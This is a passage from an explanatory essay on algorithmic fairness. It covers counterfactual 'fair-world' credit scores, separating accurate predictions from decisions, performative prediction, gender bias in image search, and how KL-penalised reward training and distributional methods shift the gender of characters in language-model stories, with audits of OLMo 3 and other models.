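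The bank could reply that a career is a legitimate reason to rate someone a higher risk. If the bank is right, only the last 30 points need correcting, and Amina's fair-world figure is about 60%. A lender that breaks even at 75% would accept her at 97% and refuse her at 60%. More data on repayment can't settle this, because the dispute is about whether Amina should be held responsible for a choice of degree that her gender influenced. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl remove every effect of the protected attribute because they think many current laws require it, but they accept that the law may later allow some to remain.

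People can also get the facts in a graph wrong. *Privilege Scores* tested this with simulated loan applicants whose gender affected a variable that the assumed graph treated as independent of gender. Each method estimated the difference between each person's real and fair-world figures. The typical error was about 11 percentage points for warping and 10 for fairadapt with the correct graph, and rose to 13 and 15 with the faulty one. Even the smallest of these errors is twice the five-point gap between 80% and the break-even rate in the loan example, so a lender could easily approve or refuse such a borrower by mistake.

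A defender can answer that any claim that discrimination caused a gap rests on causal assumptions, and that a graph at least lets others see and criticise them. That is a good reason to draw the graph, but a much weaker one for basing loan decisions on it.

### The same person in another world

It is hard to say what the borrower would be like if race or gender had never affected her life. She might have gone to other schools, entered another profession and never needed this loan. Warping deals with this by assuming she would keep her rank within her group. No data can test that assumption for an individual, because we can observe her only in the actual world.

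The construction also assumes that nothing else in the graph affects the protected attribute. But Fazelpour and Lipton cite research suggesting that unemployment, imprisonment and poverty influence how people classify their own race and that of others. If poverty partly determines whom people regard as Black, then a graph with arrows running only from race to poverty is wrong, and it's no longer clear what a world "without the effects of race" would be.

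Warping can be defended as a rule for comparing people that makes no claim about how they would have done in other circumstances. For instance, a university might compare each applicant with others from the same school because it thinks coming top of a bad school deserves credit, without having to imagine how she would have done elsewhere. This defence seems sound for admissions or prizes, where the university is rewarding merit. It is weaker for the lender, because under it a borrower's rank within her group is no longer an estimate of her chance of repaying in any world.

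### Acting on an ideal

Fazelpour and Lipton object mainly to what happens when people act on such figures. They criticise a method that political philosophers call ideal theory, in which people describe a just world, treat each departure from it as an injustice and try to close the gap. Closing one gap can make matters worse if nobody has asked what caused it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, a perfectly just society might pay no attention to race, but it doesn't follow that an unjust one should end affirmative action, which exists to address the effects of past discrimination.

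They give a similar example from machine learning, using data on applicants to a graduate programme in computer science. The method had to select men and women at equal rates without using gender. It did so by favouring applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction. This disadvantaged women who applied to work on machine learning, which fewer women had chosen. Warping uses the protected attribute openly, so it need not have this fault, but the example shows that equal totals can hide harm to some of the people a method is meant to help.

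The loans could also do harm. A family that defaults can lose its home and its chance of borrowing again, and there would be 40 defaults rather than the 20 implied by the fair-world score. But refusing the loans would hurt the 60 borrowers who would have repaid and kept whatever the loan bought. Counting only the borrowers, the loans do more harm than good if one default hurts a family more than one and a half times as much as one successful loan helps it. In the fair world, that threshold would be four times.

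Fazelpour and Lipton would keep ideals but, like Anderson, treat each one as a hypothesis about how to solve a problem and revise it if it fails. For example, a lender could offer loans at the fair-world score to a limited number of borrowers, with someone else covering the losses, and track those borrowers for several years. It might find that the loans helped, or that the same money would have done more good as savings.

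People can also use a fair-world model to look for the source of a gap without basing any individual decision on it. *Privilege Scores* did this with data on 22,407 American law students. Black students' predicted chance of passing the bar exam was on average 15 percentage points lower in the real world than in the estimated fair one, and 11 of those points came through their scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test. These numbers also depend on the assumed graph, but a law school can use them to decide where to look first without telling any student that her chance of passing is higher than it is.

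## Accurate predictions, separate decisions

A lender can help borrowers whose families suffered discrimination without using the scores they would have in a fair world. It can keep their true repayment chance of 60% and lower its required chance from 75% to 60%. It would make the same 100 loans, but would know in advance that they will lose $6,000 and could ask who should pay. On what we can call the separation view, a model should describe the world as accurately as possible, and values belong in what people do with the description.

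### Rudner's belt buckles and Jeffrey's monkey

Philosophers of science debated a version of this view in the 1950s. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't do their work without making ethical judgements. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, and because evidence never proves a hypothesis, they have to decide when it is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner made the same point about the usual 5% and 1% significance levels, which are conventions about how much risk of error to take.

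Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, scientists should assign them probabilities instead and leave the decisions to others. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus, which a doctor is considering for a child and a vet for a pet monkey. The same evidence of safety may be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe cannot serve both the doctor and the vet.

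Suppose tests make it 99.9% likely that a batch of vaccine is safe. Inoculation is worth the risk if that probability exceeds harm / (harm + benefit), where harm is the loss if the batch is unsafe and benefit is the gain if it is safe. If the harm to a monkey would be 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 99% and the vet should go ahead. If the harm to a child would be 9,999 times the benefit, the threshold is 99.99% and the doctor should wait for another batch. The scientist who tests the batch can report the 99.9% probability without knowing either ratio.

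Rudner had anticipated this move. He argued that reporting a probability of 99.9% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 99.9%, which takes another judgement about whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account of science doesn't look much like ordinary science, since books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele later defended a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

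Learned predictors fit Jeffrey's picture better than scientists do. A credit model gives each applicant a probability of default, and nobody has to assert that a particular applicant will default. Rudner's problem returns when someone releases the model. A developer who has tested a tool on 500 past cases must decide whether it is reliable enough to use, and she should demand more testing for bail decisions than for film recommendations. This is consistent with the separation view, because deciding how much testing to require gives her no reason to raise or lower anyone's score.

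### A planner who cares about equity

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known modern defence of separating predictions from decisions in *Algorithmic Fairness*. They write that "A preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator." They argue that a college that wants more students from a disadvantaged group should predict every applicant's success as well as it can, then admit applicants from that group at a lower predicted score. In college admissions data, they found that including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency. They conclude that the common instinct to "blind" an algorithm to race is misleading and may do harm.

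Knowing an applicant's group can help because the same record may mean different things in different groups. Suppose 800 people apply for 200 places at a college. Half have high test scores, and the other half have lower scores but took advanced courses. In the disadvantaged group, whose schools teach the advanced courses badly, the test is the better sign. (The figures are invented.)

| Applicants | Number | Would graduate if admitted | Prediction without group membership |
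|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, high test score | 300 | 60% | 65% |
| Advantaged, advanced courses | 300 | 80% | 75% |
| Disadvantaged, high test score | 100 | 80% | 65% |
| Disadvantaged, advanced courses | 100 | 60% | 75% |

A college that uses the blind predictor will choose among the 400 applicants with advanced courses. If it picks at random from them, it will admit about 50 disadvantaged students, and 150 of its 200 students will graduate. If it admits 100 disadvantaged students but still uses the blind predictor, only 140 will graduate. With a predictor that uses each applicant's group, the college can admit 100 disadvantaged students with high test scores and 100 advantaged students with advanced courses, and 160 will graduate.

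The same four researchers proved a more general result in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020). They imagine a planner who has a fixed number of places and wants to maximize the total outcomes of the people admitted, with extra weight on the disadvantaged group. Her best policy is to multiply each person's predicted outcome by their group's weight and admit the people with the highest results. If the disadvantaged group has a weight of 1.25 and everyone else has a weight of 1, a 75% cut-off for everyone else means a cut-off of 75% / 1.25, or 60%, for the disadvantaged group. The weight changes the cut-off but not the predictions, a result the paper calls "equity irrelevance".

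The result also applies to biased data. An employer may want productive workers but have only performance reviews, which underrate women. The planner should then predict the reviews accurately, adjust the predictions for what she believes about the bias, and set her cut-offs last. She should ignore the reviews only if she thinks they contain no information about productivity. But she cannot learn from the reviews alone how much they underrate women, so her prior beliefs will matter however many reviews she collects. Those beliefs concern a matter of fact, though people with different politics may well hold different ones.

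Rambachan and colleagues also consider private firms, some of which want to discriminate. They recommend that firms disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule to a regulator, and otherwise be free to use any characteristic that helps to predict the outcome. In their model this eliminates discrimination, because the regulator can make every firm with the same prediction function hire by the same rule. The model assumes that among people with the same observed characteristics, the average outcome is the same for each group. Disclosure would also expose a bank that scored applicants by postcode alone to refuse Black applicants, since the regulator could see that the bank had left out income.

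The argument depends on different cut-offs for different groups, which the law may forbid. *Manhart* let insurers predict that women would live longer but barred the employer from charging them more. If a college may not set a lower cut-off for one group, a planner who cares about equity may have a reason to alter the scores, which separate cut-offs were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Choosing what to predict

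The planner also has to know which outcome matters. Rambachan and colleagues assume a consensus about this but acknowledge that people may disagree in practice. They ask whether decisions about releasing defendants before trial should depend only on misconduct by those released. A defendant who loses his job in custody might want that loss considered too. The choice of outcome can matter a great deal. The hospital tool that Obermeyer studied predicted costs well, but its users needed to know who was ill.

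Some philosophers think such choices show that the separation view is wrong. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, a survey of how to tell acceptable from unacceptable influences of values on machine learning, calls the ideal of value-free machine learning "dead and buried". Developers make trade-offs when they choose training data, a type of model and an objective. Standard loss functions reward accuracy, which can conflict with privacy or fairness, so a developer who ignores those values still takes a position on them.

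The best prediction depends on how accuracy is measured. Suppose a model receives identical data about ten patients, nine of whom will cost $1,000 to treat and one $51,000. If training penalises the square of each error, the best prediction for all ten is the mean, $6,000. If it penalises the size of each error, the best prediction is the median, $1,000. The hospital needs the mean for its budget, but a patient who wants to know what bill to expect may prefer the median.

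A prediction can also depend on whose errors count most in training. Suppose a model must give one risk to 900 people from a group with a 10% rate and 100 people from a group with a 40% rate. If every person counts equally, the model will predict 13%. If the two groups count equally, it will predict 25%. The model can predict 10% and 40%, however the groups are weighted, if it is given each person's group. The example supports the advice not to blind the predictor, and shows that this advice matters most when a model is too simple or has too little information.

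The survey describes two ways to limit the role of values without excluding them. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, would let scientists use values to help judge how much evidence is enough, but not as direct reasons to accept a claim. Elizabeth Anderson would allow values as long as they don't "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". By Anderson's test, a hospital may choose to predict illness instead of cost, because the data still determine how ill each patient is. A lender would fail the test if it reported an 80% chance of repayment for a borrower whose chance is 60% because it wanted to approve her loan.

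The separation view holds in this narrower form. People have to use values to choose the question, the data and the kind of error that matters, but they can still answer the question accurately. So the advice to "use the best predictor" is incomplete until someone has said what the predictor is for. The survey makes a similar point with medical software that performs well across datasets but fails in a new region because doctors there trust it too much or too little.

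### When the prediction changes the outcome

Another assumption is that the outcome stays the same whatever the model predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts change traffic, and crime forecasts may send police to places where their presence deters crime.

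In ordinary training the data are fixed. In performative prediction each model produces its own data. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using the model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss on a case Z. The performative risk is the average loss on the cases that the model helps to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Because θ affects both the loss and the cases, a model can lower this risk either by predicting the outcomes better or by making them easier to predict.

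A lending example, adapted from the paper's biased-coin example, shows the difference. Half of a bank's borrowers are riskier and half are safer. At the standard interest rate, 62% of the riskier borrowers and 38% of the safer ones miss a payment. The bank charges more for scores above 50% and less for scores below. For every four points a score is above or below 50%, the share of borrowers who miss a payment rises or falls by one point. The table shows the riskier borrowers' scores and missed payments, and the average squared error for all borrowers.

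| Model | Score | Share who then miss a payment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from the standard rate | 62% | 65% | 0.228 |
| Retrained once on the new data | 65% | 65.75% | 0.225 |
| Retrained until it stops changing | 66% | 66% | 0.224 |
| Lowest performative risk | 74% | 68% | 0.221 |

The first model was calibrated on the old data but became wrong as soon as the bank used it. The third is what Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. The last has the lowest error, even though it overstates the riskier borrowers' chance of missing a payment by six percentage points. Using it moves their actual chance further above 50% and the safer borrowers' chance further below 50%, which makes both groups' behaviour easier to predict.

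An "accurate" model could therefore be one that fits past records, one that fits the outcomes it brings about (a stable model), or one with the lowest error on those outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the last two are close under certain conditions, including that the data don't respond too sharply to changes in the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that a stable model's error can otherwise be far above the lowest possible, and develop ways to minimise that error directly. In the example, a bank that minimised it would cause more of its riskier borrowers to miss payments.

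Sometimes either of two different scores would prove accurate if a bank used it. Suppose that each borrower in a group has a 10% chance of default at a low interest rate and a 40% chance at a high one, and that the bank charges the high rate to anyone with a score above 25%. If the model gives them a score of 10%, they get the low rate and 10% of them default. If it gives them 40%, they get the high rate and 40% default. Both scores are therefore calibrated. The lower score also has a lower squared error here, but if the two chances were 60% and 90%, and the cut-off 75%, the higher score would have the lower error, because a nearly certain default is easier to predict. Neither calibration nor squared error takes into account which outcome is better for the borrower.

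A defender of separation can reasonably reply that the model should predict the outcome of each action, here a 10% chance of default at the low rate and a 40% chance at the high rate, and the bank should then choose the rate. This restores the division between describing and deciding, but it is harder to do because the bank's records cover only what happened at the rate each borrower paid. The bank may need an experiment to learn what would have happened at another rate. The reply also works less well for public forecasts. If an app tells every driver that a motorway will be jammed, the announcement may clear the road, so publishing the forecast is itself an action that can affect the traffic.

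### Pictures of people at work

Image search provides useful evidence about outputs that affect people without an official in between. Although a search engine selects existing pictures instead of making new ones, it shows its results directly to the viewer, as an image generator does.

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) reports four studies with American crowd workers. For the first, the researchers downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each of 96 occupations in July 2013, and three workers recorded the sex of the people in each picture. The researchers dropped occupations whose pictures were hard to classify, such as firefighters, who often appeared as dark silhouettes in uniform. They compared the pictures for the remaining 45 occupations with American labour statistics.

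The results were close to the real proportions but slightly exaggerated stereotypes, so mostly male occupations tended to look even more male. They also showed slightly too few women overall, so an occupation that was half women would be expected to have about 45% women in its pictures. The second study found that people whose sex matched the stereotype tended to look more professional in the pictures. In the third, participants preferred pictures that matched the stereotype when they rated results or chose an image for an occupation, even after the researchers controlled for other differences between the images.

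The fourth study tested whether search results affect beliefs. Participants' estimates of women's share of each occupation were already fairly accurate (an R² of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect fit). Manipulated search results shifted these estimates by about 7% on average. *Google image search results can shift gender bias*, a report by the science news site Labroots, explains that the pictures determined about 7% of a participant's later opinion.

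If that means a weight of 7% on the pictures and 93% on the earlier belief, the effect on the imaginary occupation would be small. Someone who correctly believed that 15% of its workers were women would raise her estimate to about 17% after seeing results with 50% women, or lower it to about 14% after seeing results with 5% women. Both the balanced pictures and the ones that exaggerated the stereotype would make her belief slightly less accurate. The experiment shows a short-term effect, so multiplying 7% by the number of searches a person makes in a lifetime would be a mistake.

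In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) found that image searches for "person" showed more men in countries with less gender equality, according to Emily Reynolds's account for the British Psychological Society, *Online search algorithms reflect – and perpetuate – gender bias* (2022). They also showed participants images that reflected either low or high inequality. According to a summary by the World Economic Forum (2022), those who saw the low-inequality images gave more egalitarian judgements about whether a profession tends to hire men or women, and were more likely to choose a woman as a job candidate.

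Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest that bias passes in a cycle between society, algorithms and users. Their experiments support two links, from unequal societies to unequal pictures and from unequal pictures to users' judgements. The remaining link, from those judgements back to the workforce, is plausible, but participants' choices between candidates in an experiment are weak evidence about how employers hire.

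Later audits show why the standard of comparison matters. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) compared image results for four professions with both labour statistics and an equal split between men and women. Rohrbach and colleagues (2026) audited Google image searches about politicians in several countries and reported mixed evidence that women are under-represented. Women's share of the results was well below half, but that could be accurate for a country where women hold few seats.

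Kay and colleagues take no position on whether designers should correct the proportions. Munson said in the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015) that designers might reach different conclusions, but he wanted them to know the consequences and choose consciously. When results go straight to viewers, designers have to choose before anyone sees a picture.

### Where someone can still decide

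The separation view works best when the people using a risk score can choose how to act on it, either case by case or by setting a rule. A hospital can predict illness accurately and then decide how many patients to help. A court that worries about unequal error rates can change its thresholds without understating a defendant's risk to the judge. But an official who detains everyone above a cut-off set by the software company isn't making a separate decision, because the company has already made it.

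Whether a chatbot leaves the decision to its user depends on the request. A manager who learns from it that 15% of an occupation's workers are women can then decide whether to recruit differently. A child who asks it for a story gets a single character, with no probability to which she could apply a threshold.

A developer who leaves the underlying model accurate and corrects only its outputs, as Deery and Bailey usually prefer, still decides for the child. Letting users choose among several pictures or stories would let them decide for themselves, but the results might not be more balanced, since participants in Kay and colleagues' third study tended to pick the stereotypical image.

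## How post-training moves a language model away from its training data

When a child asks a chatbot for a story, the character's sex depends partly on the chatbot's post-training. In the imaginary occupation, a base model that matches its data would make the character a woman in about 15 of 100 stories. If post-training favours stories about women even moderately, that number can rise a lot, whether or not anyone on the team has thought about it.

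### Reward training and its penalty

In one form of post-training, the model writes answers, a scoring program gives each answer a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward answers more likely. The scoring program is often a second model that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer, so the rewards depend on whose preferences it learned.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why developers don't simply maximise a model's average score. The model with the highest average would write only the top-scoring text. If that text was a story about a woman, every user who asked for a story would get that one. A better scoring program wouldn't solve this, because even readers who agree on the best story don't want it every time.

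The usual solution is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. For each prompt x, training then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀).

Here y is an answer that the trained model might write, r(x, y) is its reward, and π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give it. KL(π, π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, the average of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the answers the trained model writes. Developers choose β, a positive number that determines how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the base model.

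The best possible model under this objective is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where exp is the exponential function and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer starts from its base probability, and the formula multiplies this by a factor that grows with the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. If one substitutes the formula into the objective, the objective becomes β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*). The model in training cannot change the first term, and the divergence in the second is zero only if π equals π*.

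Suppose every story about a woman gets a reward of 1 and every story about a man gets 0. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels out, and the odds of a female character are the base model's odds, 15 to 85, multiplied by exp(1/β).

| β | Factor by which the odds grow | Women in 100 stories |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 1 | 15 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 57 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 100, with very rare exceptions |

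At β = 0.5, the objective is 0.15 if the share of women stays at 15%, 0.34 if it rises to 57%, and 0.05 if it rises to 100%. The penalty therefore stops the model well short of writing only about women. A developer might pick β to keep the text fluent, with no view about the sex of the characters, but that choice would still determine whether 57 or 91 of every 100 characters are women.

### The same reward for every occupation

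If the reward for a female character is the same in every occupation, it multiplies the odds of a female character by the same factor in each. The table shows the effect at β = 0.5 in four imaginary occupations, and the reward advantage that would have produced an even split in each.

| Women's share, base model | Women's share after a reward of 1 | Reward that would give 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 1.95 |
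| 15% | 57% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 88% | 0 |
| 90% | 99% | −1.10 |

Women's share rises in all four occupations, but the ranking of the occupations by that share stays the same. Someone who looked only at the increase might think that the model had overcome the stereotypes in its data.

An even split between male and female characters in every occupation would require a different reward for each occupation, including a penalty for female characters where women already hold 90% of the jobs. People who compare two stories at a time can't supply these rewards because they never see the overall proportions.

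Korbak and colleagues recommend separating the choice of a target distribution from the attempt to reach it. An objective whose optimum has 57 women when the developers wanted 50 is a specification failure.

### Asking for a proportion

A developer who wants 50 women can also state that number and let an algorithm work out the reward. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) presented an early method of this kind. The developer can set conditions on each text, such as that it is about sport, and on the whole collection, such as that half of the texts mention a woman. The training target is the distribution closest to the base model among all those that meet the conditions.

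With a single condition about women, that distribution gives each text y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(λ · φ(y)),

where φ(y) is 1 if the text mentions a woman and 0 otherwise. This is the earlier formula with λ · φ(y) in place of r(x, y)/β. To find λ, the algorithm samples many texts from the base model, weights each one by exp(λ · φ(y)), and adjusts λ until women appear in the stated share of the weighted sample. For the imaginary occupation, λ would come out at about 1.73, which multiplies the odds by 5.7 and gives 50 women.

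The weights describe the target but do not provide a way to generate new text, so the algorithm then trains a model to match the target. A sampling model, at first the base model, generates texts. Each text changes the trained model's parameters in proportion to the text's weight under the target divided by its probability under the sampling model, so a text counts for more if the sampling model generates it less often than the target requires. Whenever the trained model gets closer to the target than the sampling model is, it replaces the sampling model.

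Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2 that they had trained on Wikipedia biographies. Before they applied it, 7.4% of the biographies the model generated were about women. With a target of 50%, the share rose to 36.7% according to their table, or 35.6% according to their text. The task was harder when they kept that target and also required every biography to be about a scientist. In that test, 74.7% were about scientists and 28.8% were about women. The researchers had specified the targets exactly, so these shortfalls are technical failures.

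GPT-2 is a very old model, so the result is weak evidence of how close a current model could get. The further training mentioned earlier, which teaches a model to produce numbers in stated proportions, is a more recent attempt at a similar goal.

### Why reward training makes outputs less varied

Khalifa and colleagues also tried penalised reward training on tasks where each text had to meet a condition. In one task, they rewarded very positive text and collected 10,000 samples. Although the penalty was meant to preserve variety, 4,418 of the samples were the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!"

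GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that such results often follow from the objective itself. Under the formula for π*, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers a and b is

π*(a|x)/π*(b|x) = π₀(a|x)/π₀(b|x) × exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b))/β).

Small differences in reward can therefore become large differences in probability. With β at 0.001, if one answer's reward is just 0.01 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's becomes about 22,000 times what it was in the base model. A model that matches this target exactly will almost always write the answer with the higher reward.

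Equal rewards don't restore variety either. Suppose a mathematics problem has two correct proofs, a checking program gives both the same reward, and the base model writes one of them 85 times for every 15 times it writes the other. The ratio stays at 85 to 15 whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the base model rarely writes. Here, a bonus of β · ln(85/15) for the rarer proof, or 0.87 at β = 0.5, would make the two proofs equally likely. They report that this change made the outputs of language models and molecule-design models more varied with no loss of quality. Giving all good answers equal probability is itself a normative target, since nothing in the data requires it.

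*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the loss of variety to the direction in which training measures divergence between the model and its target. The usual measure penalises a model heavily for writing what the target makes unlikely, but much less for leaving out what the target makes likely, so the model may produce only one kind of good answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximising average reward, which the divergence penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that outcomes with equal rewards become equally common.

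These accounts differ partly over whether training reaches π*. If it does, the divergence is zero in either direction, so any lack of variety must come from the target, which would be a specification failure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead considers models that cannot represent the target exactly. When β is small, training such a model favours getting more answers right over staying closer to the base model, which can mean repeating a few safe answers. The lost variety would then be a technical failure. Both failures can occur in the same system.

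The penalty can still be useful. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept falling without a penalty, while adding one preserved some of the base model's variety but lowered accuracy in training. Losing variety also makes a model a worse substitute for survey respondents.

### OLMo 3 at four stages of training

To see what post-training does to the sex of characters, researchers need the same model before and after it. Companies rarely publish both, but the Allen Institute for AI released the training data for OLMo 3 and a copy of the model from each stage. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compared four versions of its 7-billion-parameter model:

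- the base model
- a version after fine-tuning on about 2.1 million example exchanges
- a version after further training on pairs of better and worse answers
- a version after further training with rewards on tasks that a program can check

They asked each version for stories of up to 300 words about people in 15 occupations, with or without a university education. The prompt stated the person's gender in half of the experiment and left it to the model in the other half. Each half produced 9,600 stories across four temperatures. Another language model then classified each character's gender, and was correct for 90.5% of the stories where the prompt had stated it.

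The researchers estimated how much each stage multiplied the odds of a female character compared with the base model, using only the stories where the model chose the character's gender and adjusting for occupation, education and temperature. The last two columns convert these estimates into the share of female characters for hypothetical occupations where the base model makes 15% or 50% of characters female.

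| Version | Odds ratio against the base model (95% interval) | From 15% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example exchanges | 2.31 (1.72–3.11) | 29% | 70% |
| After pairs of answers | 2.77 (1.65–4.65) | 33% | 73% |
| After checkable tasks | 3.14 (2.14–4.62) | 36% | 76% |

All three versions are clearly above the base model, but their intervals overlap so much that the rise from one stage to the next is uncertain. Some of the difference between the base model and the others may also come from the wording of the prompts. A base model doesn't follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it a differently worded prompt that ended with the opening words of a story.

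The base model already overrepresented women relative to American labour statistics in nearly all of the 84 occupations from which the researchers chose their 15. Post-training widened this gap. The models exceeded women's real share in all but the most male-dominated occupations.

But stereotypes persisted. The odds of a female character were more than a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter. A uniform reward would have a similar effect, but the odds ratios aren't evidence that the multiplier was uniform, because the statistical model used a single effect for each stage across all occupations. The shares for individual occupations are better evidence, and in them male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to get a female character.

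Gadhia and colleagues then searched the example exchanges for an explanation. They counted 2.41 million female words, such as "she" and "aunt", and 2.24 million male ones, a female surplus of 7.7%. If fine-tuning had passed this surplus on, the odds of a female character would have risen by about 8%, but they more than doubled. Most mentions of the 15 occupations in the exchanges were also male, which should have pushed the model toward male characters. So the model probably didn't just copy these frequencies. The data could still have caused the shift, because a few thousand stories with heroines might change how a model writes stories while hardly affecting a count of millions of words.

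When the prompt stated the gender, post-training made the content of stories about men more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. Stories about women became more varied by 0.27 standard deviations after training on the example exchanges, but showed no clear increase after the later stages. The base model's stories about women had been slightly more varied than its stories about men, and post-training reversed this. It also made the stories less positive, though less so for women. Post-training therefore doesn't always reduce variety, at least in a comparison of stories written from these differently worded prompts.

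### Audits of finished models

Studies of finished models cover more systems and more occupations, though they can't show which stage of training produced a result. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story about someone in each of 106 occupations. They repeated each request 75 times and inferred the main character's gender from the name, which was accurate for about 99% of the 3,000 stories they checked by hand.

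Across the ten models, women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men made up more than 80% in only five. Men's average share was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in the labour statistics, depending on the model.

Chen and colleagues also ranked the occupations by the share of men in each model's stories. They compared this ranking with the labour statistics and with people's ratings, published in 2003, of how male each occupation seemed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The models scored between 0.34 and 0.66 against the statistics and between 0.46 and 0.74 against the ratings, and all ten were closer to the ratings. Garg and colleagues' word embedding had also followed stereotypes more closely than census figures. If the base model had already learned the stereotypes, a uniform reward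 would produce this pattern, with more women in the stories but the old ranking of occupations.

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, found something that a uniform reward cannot explain. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for over 1.5 million short profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. Women were overrepresented among engineers, software developers and nurses, but men were overrepresented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. A uniform reward for female characters would have raised women's share in all of these.

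The models also tended to give workers in the same occupation the same gender. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave the same gender to every worker, GPT-4 to 99% of workers, and Gemini to 89%. Post-training that reduces variety in a model's output could cause this, as could sampling settings that favour the most likely word.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the model's profiles was the minority in the labour statistics. In 20 of those 27, the profiles were mostly of women. Women are 23% of American chefs, but between 59% and 100% of the chefs in the models' profiles. They are 15% of engineers, the same share as in the imaginary occupation, but 78% of the engineers in Gemini's profiles. Going from 15% to 78% requires multiplying the odds that an engineer is a woman by about 20.

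The audit's estimate of the average shift is less reliable. For an occupation that is about 36% women, van der Linden and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral raise women's share by 7 to 11 percentage points and that Gemini lowers it by 8. When they pool the four models, they estimate a fall of 6 points, which is hard to reconcile with a rise in three of the four. The estimate evidently depends a lot on the statistical method.

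Departures from the actual workforce are larger for race. On average, white workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Hispanic workers overrepresented by 17. Overall, Gemini's racial mix within occupations was nearly as varied as the real one, but 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic.

### What caused the shift towards women

Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training increases women's share of main characters. They point out that GPT-2 XL, which came out before developers adopted today's post-training methods, made 82% of its main characters male. But GPT-2 XL is also smaller and older than the models they compared it with, and it learned from different text, so any of these differences could be responsible. Comparing OLMo 3 before and after post-training is fairer and supports their view, although this is only one small model and the problem with the prompts remains.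 OLMo 3's base model already produced more female than male main characters, so post-training can't be the whole explanation.

These studies also do not show that the models were rewarded for female characters. OLMo 3's odds had already more than doubled after training on example exchanges, a stage in which the model imitates answers and receives no reward. Van der Linden and colleagues think that similar patterns in models from different countries suggest shared sources, such as training data. That is plausible, but they used a single prompt and acknowledge that the models may simply have reacted to it in similar ways.

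Whether developers intended the shift is also conjecture. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected an old imbalance, but they acknowledge that the pattern may have emerged without a plan. Van der Linden and colleagues link Gemini's reversals to efforts to make its output more diverse, but they cite a Google post about mistakes by Gemini's image generator, which is weak evidence about how Google trained the model to write. Neither group had access to the developers' instructions or reward models, so neither can show whether the shift was deliberate.

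A developer could easily test one explanation, that the reward model favors stories about women, by giving it pairs of stories that differ only in the character's sex. If the stories about women scored higher, the developer could use the formula for π* to predict roughly how far reward training should move the odds of a female character, and compare that prediction with the stories the finished model writes. If the scores were equal, the developer would have to look for the cause in the example answers or the base model.

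## What is lost when outputs are steered

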